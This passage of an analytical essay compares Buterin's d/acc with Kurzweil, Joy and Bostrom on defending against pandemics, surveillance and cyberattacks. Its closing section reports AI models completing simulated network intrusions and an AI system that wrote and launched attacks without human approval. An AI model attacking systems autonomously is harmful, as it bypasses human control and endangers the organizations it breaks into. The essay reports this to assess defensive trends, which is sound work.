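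- Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of new technology, and whoever cheats gets ahead.
- Without decentralization, people depend on a central authority for their safety and have to hope that the authority is not itself dangerous.

Buterin regards central control as a matter of degree and objects to some mild forms, such as the biotechnology industry's resistance to public scrutiny of food and vaccines. His best example of a failed central authority is the World Health Organization, which announced in March 2020 that Covid was not airborne and did not plainly say otherwise until late 2021. Many schools and businesses put their effort into wiping surfaces when they should have been cleaning the air. This failure is a good reason to let independent experts contradict official bodies, as hundreds of scientists did in 2020, but it is weaker evidence that people would have been better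 off without an official body.

Buterin also thinks that AI makes a bad central authority more dangerous. He quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even a cruel emperor had limited attention and had to work through local officials, so people far from the capital kept some freedom. With AI, a government could watch everyone at once. It could let a protest happen and quietly arrest the participants later. Buterin noted that OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that 500 people could rule a country with similar tools. Robot soldiers would not refuse orders. Drexler saw much the same danger in 1986 and hoped that democracies would develop the technology first, but Buterin would rather prevent anyone from having that much control.

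### Sharing air readings without revealing who sent them

Defenders often need information about people, which makes surveillance tempting. In the pandemic that Buterin imagines for 2042, thousands of people share readings from pocket air testers so that others can avoid infected places. A record of those readings could also reveal where each owner works and sleeps. Zero-knowledge proofs would let the owners show that their readings are genuine without revealing who they are. A simple system could work like this:

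1. The manufacturer gives each tester a secret key, which it uses to sign its readings, and publishes a list of matching public keys that anyone can use to check the signatures.
2. The tester signs a reading together with the hour and the district.
3. The owner's phone produces a proof that some tester on the list signed this reading. The proof does not reveal which one.
4. The phone also sends a code calculated from the tester's secret key and the hour. A second reading from the same tester in that hour would produce the same code, so the server can reject it, but nobody can trace the code back to the tester.
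5. The server checks the proof and adds the reading to a public map.

The server never receives the signature, so it needs another way to detect a fake. The phone turns the signature check into a long calculation and locks in all the steps. The server then tests the calculation at unpredictable points. If a false calculation had an even chance of passing each test, it would pass twenty of them less than once in a million tries.

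A map can still give people away. If only one house in a village has a tester, everyone knows where the village's readings come from. Buterin would therefore also use differential privacy, which adds random noise so that one person's data makes little difference to the published result. In a simple version, each tester reports the truth three times out of four and the opposite the rest of the time. If a share *p* of the testers have detected the virus, the expected share of positive reports is

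¾*p* + ¼(1 − *p*) = ¼ + ½*p*

Suppose 300 of 1,000 testers report the virus. Then *p* is about 10 percent, so roughly 100 testers have really detected it, but nobody can tell which ones. The noise typically shifts the estimate by nearly three percentage points. An error of that size is tolerable during an epidemic, but it would hide the first few cases. An agency that collected the true results and added noise only to the total would need much less noise, but people would have to trust the agency.

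Cryptography can't solve every problem of trust. Someone could cause a false alarm by holding a tester over a contaminated sample, and somebody has to decide which manufacturers belong on the list. Still, these methods improve on both Kurzweil's surveillance and Cascio's openness, because the public can inspect how the system works while its users stay anonymous.

### One person with a pandemic agent

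The hardest case for both sides is Joy's lone biologist who can make a pandemic agent. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A pathogen that one person could make and that would kill billions would pose the same problem. Punishment does not deter people who want destruction even if they die in it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is like that, or more than 8,000 in a world of eight billion.

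Bostrom imagined a society that stops attacks that could start a pandemic by making everyone wear a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. AI programs analyze the video and sound in real time and send anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or call the police. The programs blur intimate body parts, and other people monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom estimated that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of the world's output. Every country would have to take part, because one undetected attack anywhere could start the pandemic. He compared a country that refused on privacy grounds to a failed state that shelters pirates.

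Bostrom also argued that waiting for proof of the danger might be fatal. A scientist could publish a result one week and a blogger could explain how to misuse it the next, leaving only hours or days to respond. Governments might therefore have to build the system in advance and keep it on standby. He called this "turnkey totalitarianism" and acknowledged that it would be a risk even if nobody intended to activate the system.

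Bostrom argues that surveillance would protect against a wide range of dangers, which is a reason in its favor that other reasons may outweigh. He did not conclude that governments should build a surveillance system, and he told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". When a reader of the critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* pointed this out, its author admitted to having been "a little sloppy" in describing Bostrom's view.

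Such a system would have to be very accurate. Bostrom suggested that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. To stay within that limit, the authorities could misjudge only one innocent person in 10,000. If they misjudged one in a thousand, they would jail eight million. Even if they caught 99.9 percent of the plotters, eight would still be free.

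The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* raises the objection that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is surely true, but Bostrom had already guessed that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 percent, because in many cases a handful of attackers would be enough.

Buterin's answer to the freedom tag is that "the center is often itself the source of risk". The history of biological weapons supports him. The Soviet government ran the largest known secret program, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's own biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Governments would probably exempt their militaries from the tags, as Buterin expects them to do with AI safety rules, so some of the people best able to make a pandemic agent would go unmonitored.

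But lone attackers remain dangerous even if governments are dangerous too, and Buterin's clean air and early warnings might not be enough protection against them. If a disease spread as easily as measles, where one person may infect 15 others, these measures would have to prevent more than 93 percent of infections to make the outbreak shrink. An attacker who knew about the filters might also choose a germ that spreads other than through the air. Bostrom rightly argued that speeding up protection is not a complete answer if destruction still has the advantage once both sides' technology has matured.

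Both men also discuss the production of genetic material to order, which authorities could control without watching everyone. Buterin noted that a person can design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the finished material within five days. Bostrom suggested leaving this work to a few closely monitored companies and checking the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories. These central controls would apply only to a few dangerous orders and jobs. They would stop many amateurs, though probably not a government or an expert with the right equipment. They are much easier to justify than the tags, and Buterin's case against central power offers no strong objection to them.

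Bostrom and Buterin rely on some of the same cryptography. Bostrom suggested that surveillance could require the consent of several independent parties and show officials only the information they legitimately need. This might prevent a single corrupt official from abusing the system, but a government that controlled all the parties could still change the rules. Buterin had hoped that people might keep their privacy online even if cameras watched them everywhere else, an idea he took from the economist David Friedman. Encryption would not preserve that privacy for dissidents wearing the tags, because the cameras around their necks would capture whatever they typed.

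### What still takes a government

Several defenses that Buterin recommends depend on governments, though usually on their money, standards or records rather than their police.

| Defense | What people can do themselves | What usually takes a government |
|---|---|---|
| Clean indoor air | Buy a filter for their home | Set building standards and equip public schools |
| Wastewater monitoring | Analyze published results | Give access to sewers and pay for routine testing |
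| Open-source vaccines | Share recipes and make doses locally | Approve trials and buy doses for people who cannot pay |
| Anonymous proof of citizenship | Prove they are citizens without giving a name | Issue the passport behind the proof |

None of this contradicts d/acc, since a town council can pay for air filters without spying on anyone. Buterin also accepts some central authority, since his proposed soft pause would let international bodies switch off most of the world's AI chips. A decentralized defense can still leave people exposed if the government they depend on is poor, corrupt or indifferent.

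Companies can also hold central control. Buterin praised the satellite network Starlink for keeping Ukraine connected during the war, but a single company owns it. Elon Musk, who controls that company, confirmed in 2023 that he had refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Solar panels have a similar weakness. A village can use them to get electricity without a national grid, but it cannot make them, and Chinese factories produce more than 80 percent of the world's supply. Unlike Starlink's service, though, panels the village has already bought keep working if the seller cuts it off.

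A deeper criticism is that large groups can usually build whatever small groups can, and much more. A defense that villagers can afford helps them only if a richer attacker cannot overwhelm it. To address this, Buterin favors tools that protect better than they destroy, but such tools may not exist for every threat.

Decentralized groups also struggle to stop people who do harm, as Buterin learned at Gitcoin. He calls mob justice the standard example of decentralized government going wrong, and he observed that even very democratic organizations often leave decisions about wrongdoers to a central board. He also conceded that when central authority is distant, local strongmen may be free to steal and oppress. People sometimes need a distant power to protect them from local ones. In 1957, nine Black students were able to attend Central High School in Little Rock because President Eisenhower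 sent soldiers to enforce a court order that the governor of Arkansas had defied.

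## Defense against disease

Protection from epidemics has long depended on distant authorities, and Kurzweil wanted to strengthen them. In 2005 he praised the World Health Organization for helping to coordinate the response to SARS, a deadly coronavirus that had spread from China two years earlier. Buterin uses the same organization as his main example of a failed authority because of its statements about Covid. Kurzweil hoped that laboratories would quickly produce treatments for new germs, whereas Buterin wants to change buildings so that most outbreaks don't spread far.

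### Kurzweil's race for antiviral drugs

In 2000, Kurzweil called for "immune" responses to each technology but did not describe the biological one. The SARS outbreak led him to be more specific. The Kurzweil Library's *With SARS, Antivirus Arms Race Heats Up* (2003) quotes him calling defenses against viruses the most important protection to work on "right now".

By 2005 he no longer expected there to be time to develop a separate countermeasure against each new germ, so he wanted drugs that would work against many viruses. He had high hopes for RNA interference, a natural process by which cells silence particular genes, because a drug might use it to silence a virus's genes. He also proposed testing random blood samples around the world for unknown germs, and he asked Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defenses.

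Kurzweil was confident partly because scientists were sequencing genomes faster and faster. In his remarks in *Kurzweil, Ray*, a page on the management writer Tom Peters's website, he said that sequencing HIV had taken 15 years and sequencing SARS 31 days. The first figure is wrong, since researchers isolated HIV in 1983 and published its genome in 1985, but sequencing did get faster. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus less than two weeks after the authorities in Wuhan first reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases.

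Developing a treatment still takes much more work once a genome is known. Health workers ended the SARS outbreak in July 2003 without an approved vaccine or drug, by finding and isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. RNA interference has also been slow to produce treatments. Regulators approved the first drug to use it in 2018, for a rare hereditary nerve disease, and by 2025 they had approved none for a viral infection.

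Kurzweil blamed regulation for much of the delay. In a piece for the online magazine Edge, he pointed out that bioterrorists do not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, while scientists working on defenses do. He thought antivirus software had kept up with computer viruses because nobody regulated it. But unlike a programmer, who can withdraw a faulty update the same day, a doctor cannot withdraw a faulty vaccine from people who have already had it.

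### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 Kurzweil and Joy agreed in opposing the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. American scientists had reconstructed the virus, which killed about 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and the government had put its full genome in GenBank, a public database. Kurzweil objected first. According to KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005), he called the decision "extremely dangerous" on 9 October and wanted the data removed immediately.

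Eight days later the *New York Times* published *A recipe for destruction*, in which Kurzweil and Joy (2005) argued that publishing the genome was more dangerous than publishing the design of an atomic bomb. They wrote that an attacker would need no plutonium or enriched uranium, and that a virus could kill tens of millions of people, compared with perhaps one million for a bomb in a modern city. The weblog Boing Boing (2005) reprinted the passage in which they called publication "extremely foolish".

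They suggested publishing particular findings about the virus, such as a mutation that might explain why it was so deadly, and sharing the full genome only with researchers who could keep it secure. They wanted scientific organizations to agree on international limits for such publications. They did not ask scientists to stop studying the virus. They also wanted a new Manhattan Project against natural and artificial viruses, to "put more stones on the defensive side", a line the Foresight Institute quoted in its notice of the article.

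Each man had moved toward the other. Joy had written in 2000 that shields would come too late, but now he was asking for one. Kurzweil thought computer viruses were under control because the people who fight them shared knowledge freely, yet he wanted to restrict knowledge about a biological virus. Both wanted to continue the research, withhold one dangerous document and spend heavily on defense, which combines fine-grained relinquishment with the defense-first position. They had mostly disagreed about giving up whole fields, so they had little to argue about over a single genome.

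Two weeks later President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic, mainly because of the bird flu then spreading in Asia. Congress approved most of the money, but it was a single sum and much less than Kurzweil wanted governments to spend every year.

As far as anyone knows, nobody has used the 1918 genome to do harm in the 21 years since its publication. That is weak evidence that publication was safe, because a disaster can be likely enough to worry about and still not happen for decades. Publishing the Covid genome in 2020 let vaccine designers start work at once and gave attackers little, since the virus was already spreading. The 1918 virus had been gone for decades, so its genome could not help to end an outbreak, although supporters of publication expected it to help scientists detect and resist future ones. Joy and Kurzweil could consistently have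 opposed publishing the 1918 genome and welcomed the release of the Covid genome.

### What beginners can do with information

Kurzweil and Joy admitted that making the virus would be difficult but treated the genome as essentially a weapon design. A published design is more dangerous when more people have the skill to use it, and AI might increase their number by coaching beginners. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.

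The participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus. None of the tasks involved a dangerous virus. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the central tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

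A difference that small could easily be chance, but with only nine successes in all, the trial could not rule out a sizable effect either. In an analysis they designed afterward, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect on success. However, people with AI tended to get further before they got stuck. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

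The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months. Later models may help more, and the trial did not include trained biologists, the people Joy worried about most. Worryingly, about one beginner in seventeen completed the central tasks, and most of those who did had no AI. But they had a laboratory and supplies, which a lone attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

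### Clean air, sewers, tests and open vaccines

Buterin's biological program starts with people's surroundings. His model in *My techno-optimism* is the nineteenth-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning up the water. London built its sewers largely to remove a stench that many officials wrongly blamed for disease, but the sewers still helped end cholera in the city. Such a defense can work against a germ that nobody has identified, and it doesn't require people to change their habits. Buterin hopes it would also make mandates unnecessary.

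An air filter dilutes whatever is in the air. A fan pulls air through a dense mat of fibers, which trap the particles that carry viruses, and blows the cleaned air back into the room. Suppose a bedroom receives 30 cubic meters of fresh air an hour and a filter cleans another 60. If ventilation and the filter are the only things removing the virus, its concentration settles at

30 / (30 + 60) = ⅓

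of what it would be without the filter. This protects someone on the other side of the room, but someone leaning over a coughing patient breathes in the virus before it can reach the filter.

Germicidal ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of viruses and bacteria so they can no longer multiply. Conventional lamps can injure eyes and skin, so installers enclose them in a unit that air flows through or aim them at the space near the ceiling. Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates the outer layers of the skin and eyes, so they might be able to disinfect the air between two people while they talk. The lamps also produce some ozone, which is harmful in large amounts. Buterin's fund Balvi has supported research on far-UVC.

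Wastewater monitoring works because infected people shed traces of many viruses when they use the toilet. By testing one sewer sample for a virus's genetic material, a laboratory can detect infection among thousands of people, including those who feel well and would never see a doctor. In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine. Kurzweil's random blood tests had the same purpose, but sewer sampling does not require anyone to give blood. It cannot show who is infected, so identifying those people requires further testing.

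Home tests can identify individual cases. The cheapest kind is a strip that shows a line if it detects a viral protein. Molecular tests can find an infection earlier because they copy the virus's genetic material until even a small trace is detectable, but they have usually required expensive equipment. Testing prevents infections only if people act on the result, which is difficult for someone who loses a day's pay by staying home. Institutions can act on results more easily. CIDRAP's *Point-of-care respiratory virus testing in nursing homes could prevent hospital transfers* describes a randomized trial in 20 Toronto nursing homes, some of which received their own molecular testing instrument.

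Buterin wants developers to publish their vaccine recipes so that manufacturers anywhere can make the vaccine and outsiders can check it. He imagines a nasal spray that people could give themselves, and he wants a vaccine to be available to people everywhere within a month of the start of a pandemic.

### How several weak defenses add up

An example shows how air filters and simple precautions could together stop a pandemic like the one Buterin imagines for 2042. Suppose each case would infect three other people. If filters in buildings prevent 40 percent of infections, each case infects

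3 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.8

people, and the outbreak keeps growing. Now suppose that 60 percent of people also take precautions, such as wearing a mask, and that these are 80 percent effective. The number falls to

1.8 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.94

and the outbreak shrinks. With the precautions but no filters, each case would still infect about 1.6 people.

At 0.94, however, the outbreak shrinks very slowly, so defenders gain a great deal by pushing the number well below one. If each round of infections takes five days, new cases take almost two months to halve, and 1,000 current cases lead to about 14,600 more before the disease dies out. Buterin's imaginary pandemic is gone after two months. To get from 1,000 cases to one in that time, each case would have to infect only about 0.56 others, and the 1,000 cases would lead to about 1,300 more.

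The example also assumes that careful and careless people mix evenly. If the 40 percent who take no precautions mostly meet one another, each case among them still infects about 1.8 people, and the disease keeps spreading in that group.

### Trials of cleaner air

The 40 percent in the example is a guess, and the results of recent trials are discouraging. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 91 English care homes, some of which were randomly chosen to get portable filters. The filters went into each home's busiest shared rooms and the bedrooms of up to 16 residents who agreed to take part. Among the 1,158 residents in the main comparison, those with filters averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter and the others averaged 1.04. After adjusting for differences between the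 homes, the researchers estimated that the filters reduced infections by 8 percent, but the result was compatible with anything from a 36 percent reduction to a 33 percent increase.

If filters prevented only 8 percent of infections in the example above, each case would still infect about 1.4 people after the precautions, so the outbreak would grow. Even a 36 percent reduction would bring that number only just below one.

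The headline of CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes* continues "Only if they're used properly", but Hay and colleagues reported that the homes used the filters as intended. By their main measure, which was lenient, 96 percent of residents had a filter running in at least a fifth of the checks. The bedroom filters may also have been too weak, because they ran on their quietest setting to spare residents noise and cold drafts.

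The evidence for ultraviolet light is similar. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of enclosed and wall-mounted units in the shared areas of four Australian care facilities. The researchers divided each facility into two zones and ran the lamps in one, using the other as a comparison. They swapped the zones after each six-week period, with a two-week break in between, for more than two years. They counted 227 infections with the lamps on and 248 with them off. The estimated reduction was 9 percent, but the true effect could have ranged from a 23 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase.

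A second analysis, of the trend over the whole study, found 12.2 percent fewer infections per week with the lamps on, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But Shoubridge and colleagues added this analysis after the pandemic forced them to extend the study, so it deserves less weight than the one they had planned. They designed the trial to detect a 50 percent reduction, and it was too small to confirm a modest one. A review, *Environmental Disinfection in Long-Term Care Facilities*, describes a larger but weaker study of 81 nursing homes before and after they added ultraviolet units to their air conditioning. Covid cases fell slightly, but that change could also have been due to chance.

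Care homes are a hard test for clean air because staff wash, dress and feed the residents at close range. A filter cannot clean the air between a nurse and a patient before the patient breathes it, whereas a waterworks can clean all of a city's water before anyone drinks it. The trials also cleaned the air in only part of each resident's surroundings. Buterin wants clean air almost everywhere, which would mean staff and visitors brought fewer infections into the home. That benefit may be large, but a trial in separate homes cannot measure it.

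A French trial could provide better evidence about ultraviolet light. In the English and Australian trials, staff knew which rooms had working equipment, which may have influenced what they reported. The French protocol, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices to decrease the incidence*, describes 848 lamps in 12 nursing homes. All the lamps are switched on and look identical, but hidden filters block the ultraviolet light in half the homes. The two groups of homes were to swap conditions for a second winter, ending in April 2026.

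### What could not wait until 2020

Covid was the first real test of the fast medical response that Kurzweil had hoped for. The American company Moderna finalized its vaccine design on 13 January 2020, two days after the virus's genome became public. American regulators authorized the vaccine 340 days later.

| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Days |
|---|---|
| From the design to the first volunteer | 63 |
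| From the first volunteer to the start of the large trial | 133 |
| From the start of the large trial to the application | 126 |
| From the application to authorization | 18 |

No earlier vaccine against a new disease had been developed nearly this fast, but by then Covid had killed more than 1.6 million people by official counts. The table partly supports Kurzweil's complaint about regulators. They reviewed the application in less than three weeks, but they also required the large trial, in which researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch Covid in their daily lives.

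Making and distributing the doses took even longer. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any Covid vaccine. Roots of Progress, a nonprofit that promotes technological progress, cites an estimate that the pandemic killed 15 to 25 million people worldwide.

Buterin's goal of one month is therefore extremely ambitious. Developers could come closer by thoroughly testing a type of vaccine in advance, so that regulators would only have to check what is new, much as they do with each year's updated influenza vaccine. Publishing the recipe would help other factories begin sooner, but it doesn't replace trials. The Indian company PopVax has spent years on an open-source Covid vaccine. In March 2026 it was still preparing for human trials in Australia, according to *Vitalik Backs PopVax’s Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* (2026), a post on the website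 of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

The first antiviral drug for Covid came sooner than the vaccines because it already existed. Gilead had tested remdesivir in people with Ebola, and regulators authorized it for emergency use against Covid in May 2020. However, hospitals had to give it by infusion, and it helped patients only modestly. Regulators did not authorize Paxlovid, Pfizer's more effective pill, until December 2021. Pfizer's chemists started from a compound that the company had designed against SARS in 2003 and shelved when the outbreak ended. If somebody had paid to take that compound through early human trials, doctors might have had a second drug to try in the first weeks of 2020. Moderna's two-day vaccine design also depended on years of research into vaccines against MERS, a related coronavirus.

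Scientists can wait until a new virus appears to design a vaccine, because the design now takes only days. The research behind it takes longer, and nobody can build factories or refit every school's ventilation in the middle of an outbreak. Covid is therefore strong evidence for preparing in advance, as Kurzweil recommended in 2005 and Buterin does now. It is much weaker evidence for any particular device, and a government that spends heavily on air filters before better trials are finished may buy the wrong ones.

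Buterin wrote in 2023 that "a medium amount of funding" could make his biological program happen. The United States has since reduced funding for this kind of work. In 2025 its health department cancelled an award of about $590 million to Moderna for pandemic influenza vaccines, then wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Officials said they preferred vaccines that protect against a broader range of viruses, a goal similar to Kurzweil's wish for broad antiviral drugs. But they planned to make these vaccines from whole inactivated viruses, an older and usually slower method. The administration also proposed cutting funding for the national wastewater monitoring program from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

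Screening of synthetic DNA has had a similar setback. Under a 2024 policy, scientists with federal grants were to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that check orders for dangerous sequences. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

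## Defense of computers and of public information

Kurzweil's main evidence that people could defend themselves against engineered germs and nanomachines was the "immune system" that had evolved against computer viruses. He offered it as a "test case." He estimated that the damage from computer viruses was much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit of computers, and took "a small measure of comfort" from that.

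In 2000 this immune system consisted largely of antivirus companies. When a new virus appeared, an analyst picked out a piece of code that identified it, and the company sent that piece to its customers' computers, which blocked any file containing it. The method works well for everyone except the people the virus reaches first.

Kurzweil's figure is an average, and an average over a short period can miss the largest losses. Suppose computers bring the world $10 trillion of benefit a year and ordinary viruses do $5 billion of damage, or 0.05 percent of the benefit. If there is also a 2 percent chance each year of an attack that does $20 trillion of damage, expected losses rise by $400 billion a year, to about 4 percent of the benefit. Yet there is a two-in-three chance that 20 years will pass without such an attack, and anyone averaging over those years would get Kurzweil's result. His ratio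 of damage to benefit also falls whenever people find new uses for computers, even if the defenses get no better.

Computers are also much easier to restore than bodies. A technician can erase an infected machine and reinstall everything from yesterday's backup. Buterin suggests in *My techno-optimism* that people might eventually upload their minds to computers and protect themselves in the same way. For now, success against computer viruses is weak evidence that defense would work as well against biological ones.

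### Worms and ransomware after 2000

The record of defense against malicious software got worse after Kurzweil wrote. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer initially doubled its numbers every 8.5 seconds and reached most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes, far too quickly for an analyst to respond. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Many had also not installed a two-month-old Microsoft patch in May 2017, when WannaCry spread to about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The US National Security Agency had discovered the flaw WannaCry used and kept it secret for its own use until somebody leaked the agency's tools. This supports Buterin's suspicion that central authorities are often a source of danger.

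A month later, Russian military hackers released NotPetya through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost nearly all the servers that controlled access to its network, and it could rebuild quickly only because a power cut happened to have taken one server in Ghana offline before the attack. If computers provided a tenth of the world's output in 2017, Kurzweil's limit of a tenth of one percent of their benefit was about $8 billion, and this one attack exceeded it. The loss was still small for the world as a whole, and Kurzweil was right that viruses would not destroy the networks.

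Kurzweil thought people were more willing to write computer viruses because the viruses were harmless, and he expected a "vastly more intense" response to replicators that could kill. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, partly tests this prediction. Criminals often attack hospitals because hospitals that cannot treat patients are under great pressure to pay. In June 2024 they attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later concluded that a delayed test result had contributed to a patient's death. Police forces have broken up several ransomware gangs, so the danger has drawn a stronger response, but the attacks continue. A strong response can also come too late, as it did with Covid, on which governments spent enormous sums, mostly after it had spread around the world.

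Defensive software can itself cause damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying medical operations. Technicians had most of the machines working again in about a week. The outage is probably the closest real example so far of what Joy feared, a shield that attacks what it is supposed to protect.

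### Proofs, sandboxes and secure chips

Buterin is more interested in building computers with fewer weaknesses than in looking for known attacks, as antivirus programs do. In *d/acc* he named formal verification, sandboxing and secure hardware among the technologies that are making this possible.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Suppose a program moves coins between accounts, and its specification requires the total number of coins to stay the same. The program reads both balances, subtracts the payment from the sender's and adds it to the recipient's. If someone sends 10 coins from an account that holds 50 to that same account, the program reads 50 twice, writes 40 as the sender's balance and then overwrites it with 60 as the recipient's, which creates 10 extra coins. A tester could try a thousand pairs of accounts without finding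 this error, but a proof has to cover every case, so an attempt to prove the program correct would fail and reveal it.

Proofs used to be laborious. In 2009 Australian researchers completed one for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof covered only about 8,700 lines of code but took roughly 20 person-years. AI programs can now write many proofs, and a simple program can check each step, so nobody has to trust the AI. Hirai (2026), in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, a talk to Ethereum developers, asked how anyone can know that what was proved corresponds to reality. The specification for the coin program, for example, does not require that only an account's owner can spend from it, so a program could satisfy the specification and still let a thief empty every account. Hirai recommended programming languages simple enough to describe in a few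 pages, so that more people can check such specifications.

Sandboxing limits the damage from the flaws that remain by confining a program so that it cannot reach the rest of the computer, much as a web page cannot normally read the files on a visitor's disk. Buterin credits the move from downloaded programs to browser-based ones with a large improvement in security. He also recommends Qubes, an operating system that keeps activities such as banking and e-mail in separate virtual computers, though he admits it is somewhat awkward to use.

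This part of d/acc has a direct connection to Drexler's circle. Mark Miller, who wrote with Drexler about markets inside computer systems, spent decades on a related method that gives each part of a program only the permissions it needs. The cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask uses a hardened form of JavaScript that he helped design.

A secure chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign messages without revealing it, so the key stays safe even if a hacker takes over the rest of the phone. Cryptocurrency owners have particular reason to want one. Buterin notes that hundreds of billions of dollars are available to anyone who can break into the right wallets, and that most of it has remained unstolen for over a decade. This is better evidence than Kurzweil's because thieves have a strong reason to try, but like his, it is an average that can hide a disaster.

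In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. They tampered with the web page where its managers approved transfers, so the managers saw a routine transfer but signed a different one. The cryptography itself worked as designed. Buterin had written in 2023 that wallets should do much more to help users understand what they are signing.

He also thinks poor security concentrates power. Spam has left a few large companies handling most of the world's e-mail and made it very hard to run an independent mail server. For similar reasons, many websites block visitors who hide their location. In both cases, people gave up some decentralization because nobody had built a defense that preserved it.

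### How AI has changed attack and repair

In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on a simulated attack against a corporate network. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The next best model completed half the steps on average. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on a second network on which every earlier model had failed.

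The institute also estimates how long a task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February the institute had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The measurements are rough, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. The simulated networks were also easy targets, because they had no active defenders, the models started with access to the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

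On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI was claiming that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A company can gain publicity by calling its own product dangerous, but the designation also obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards before releasing the model.

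Defenders have used the same abilities on a large scale. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies and researchers a specialized model to search for flaws in important software. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that the participants found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. An AI tool that Microsoft tested on the core of the Linux operating system took an average of 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw.

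Better models may explain only part of this surge. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a flaw from working out how to exploit it. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend on a set of tests that mostly measure exploitation. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws disclosed in May was 262 percent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget.

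The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This result is encouraging for defenders and fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which the attacker has few flaws left to exploit when both sides search thoroughly enough.

Finding a flaw in a program doesn't protect users until they install the repair. In the meantime, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, and the lines that changed usually point to the flaw. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes an AI system that made such comparisons around the clock, wrote attacks and launched them without human approval. Google's investigators reported the system in November 2026.

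Another attacker began working on flaws in the printing software PaperCut four days after its makers issued a warning. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* reports that the attacker broke into the first real victim in under four hours and compromised at least 395 organizations in 48 countries. The attacker gained the highest level of control at only 12 of them, so ordinary precautions still helped.

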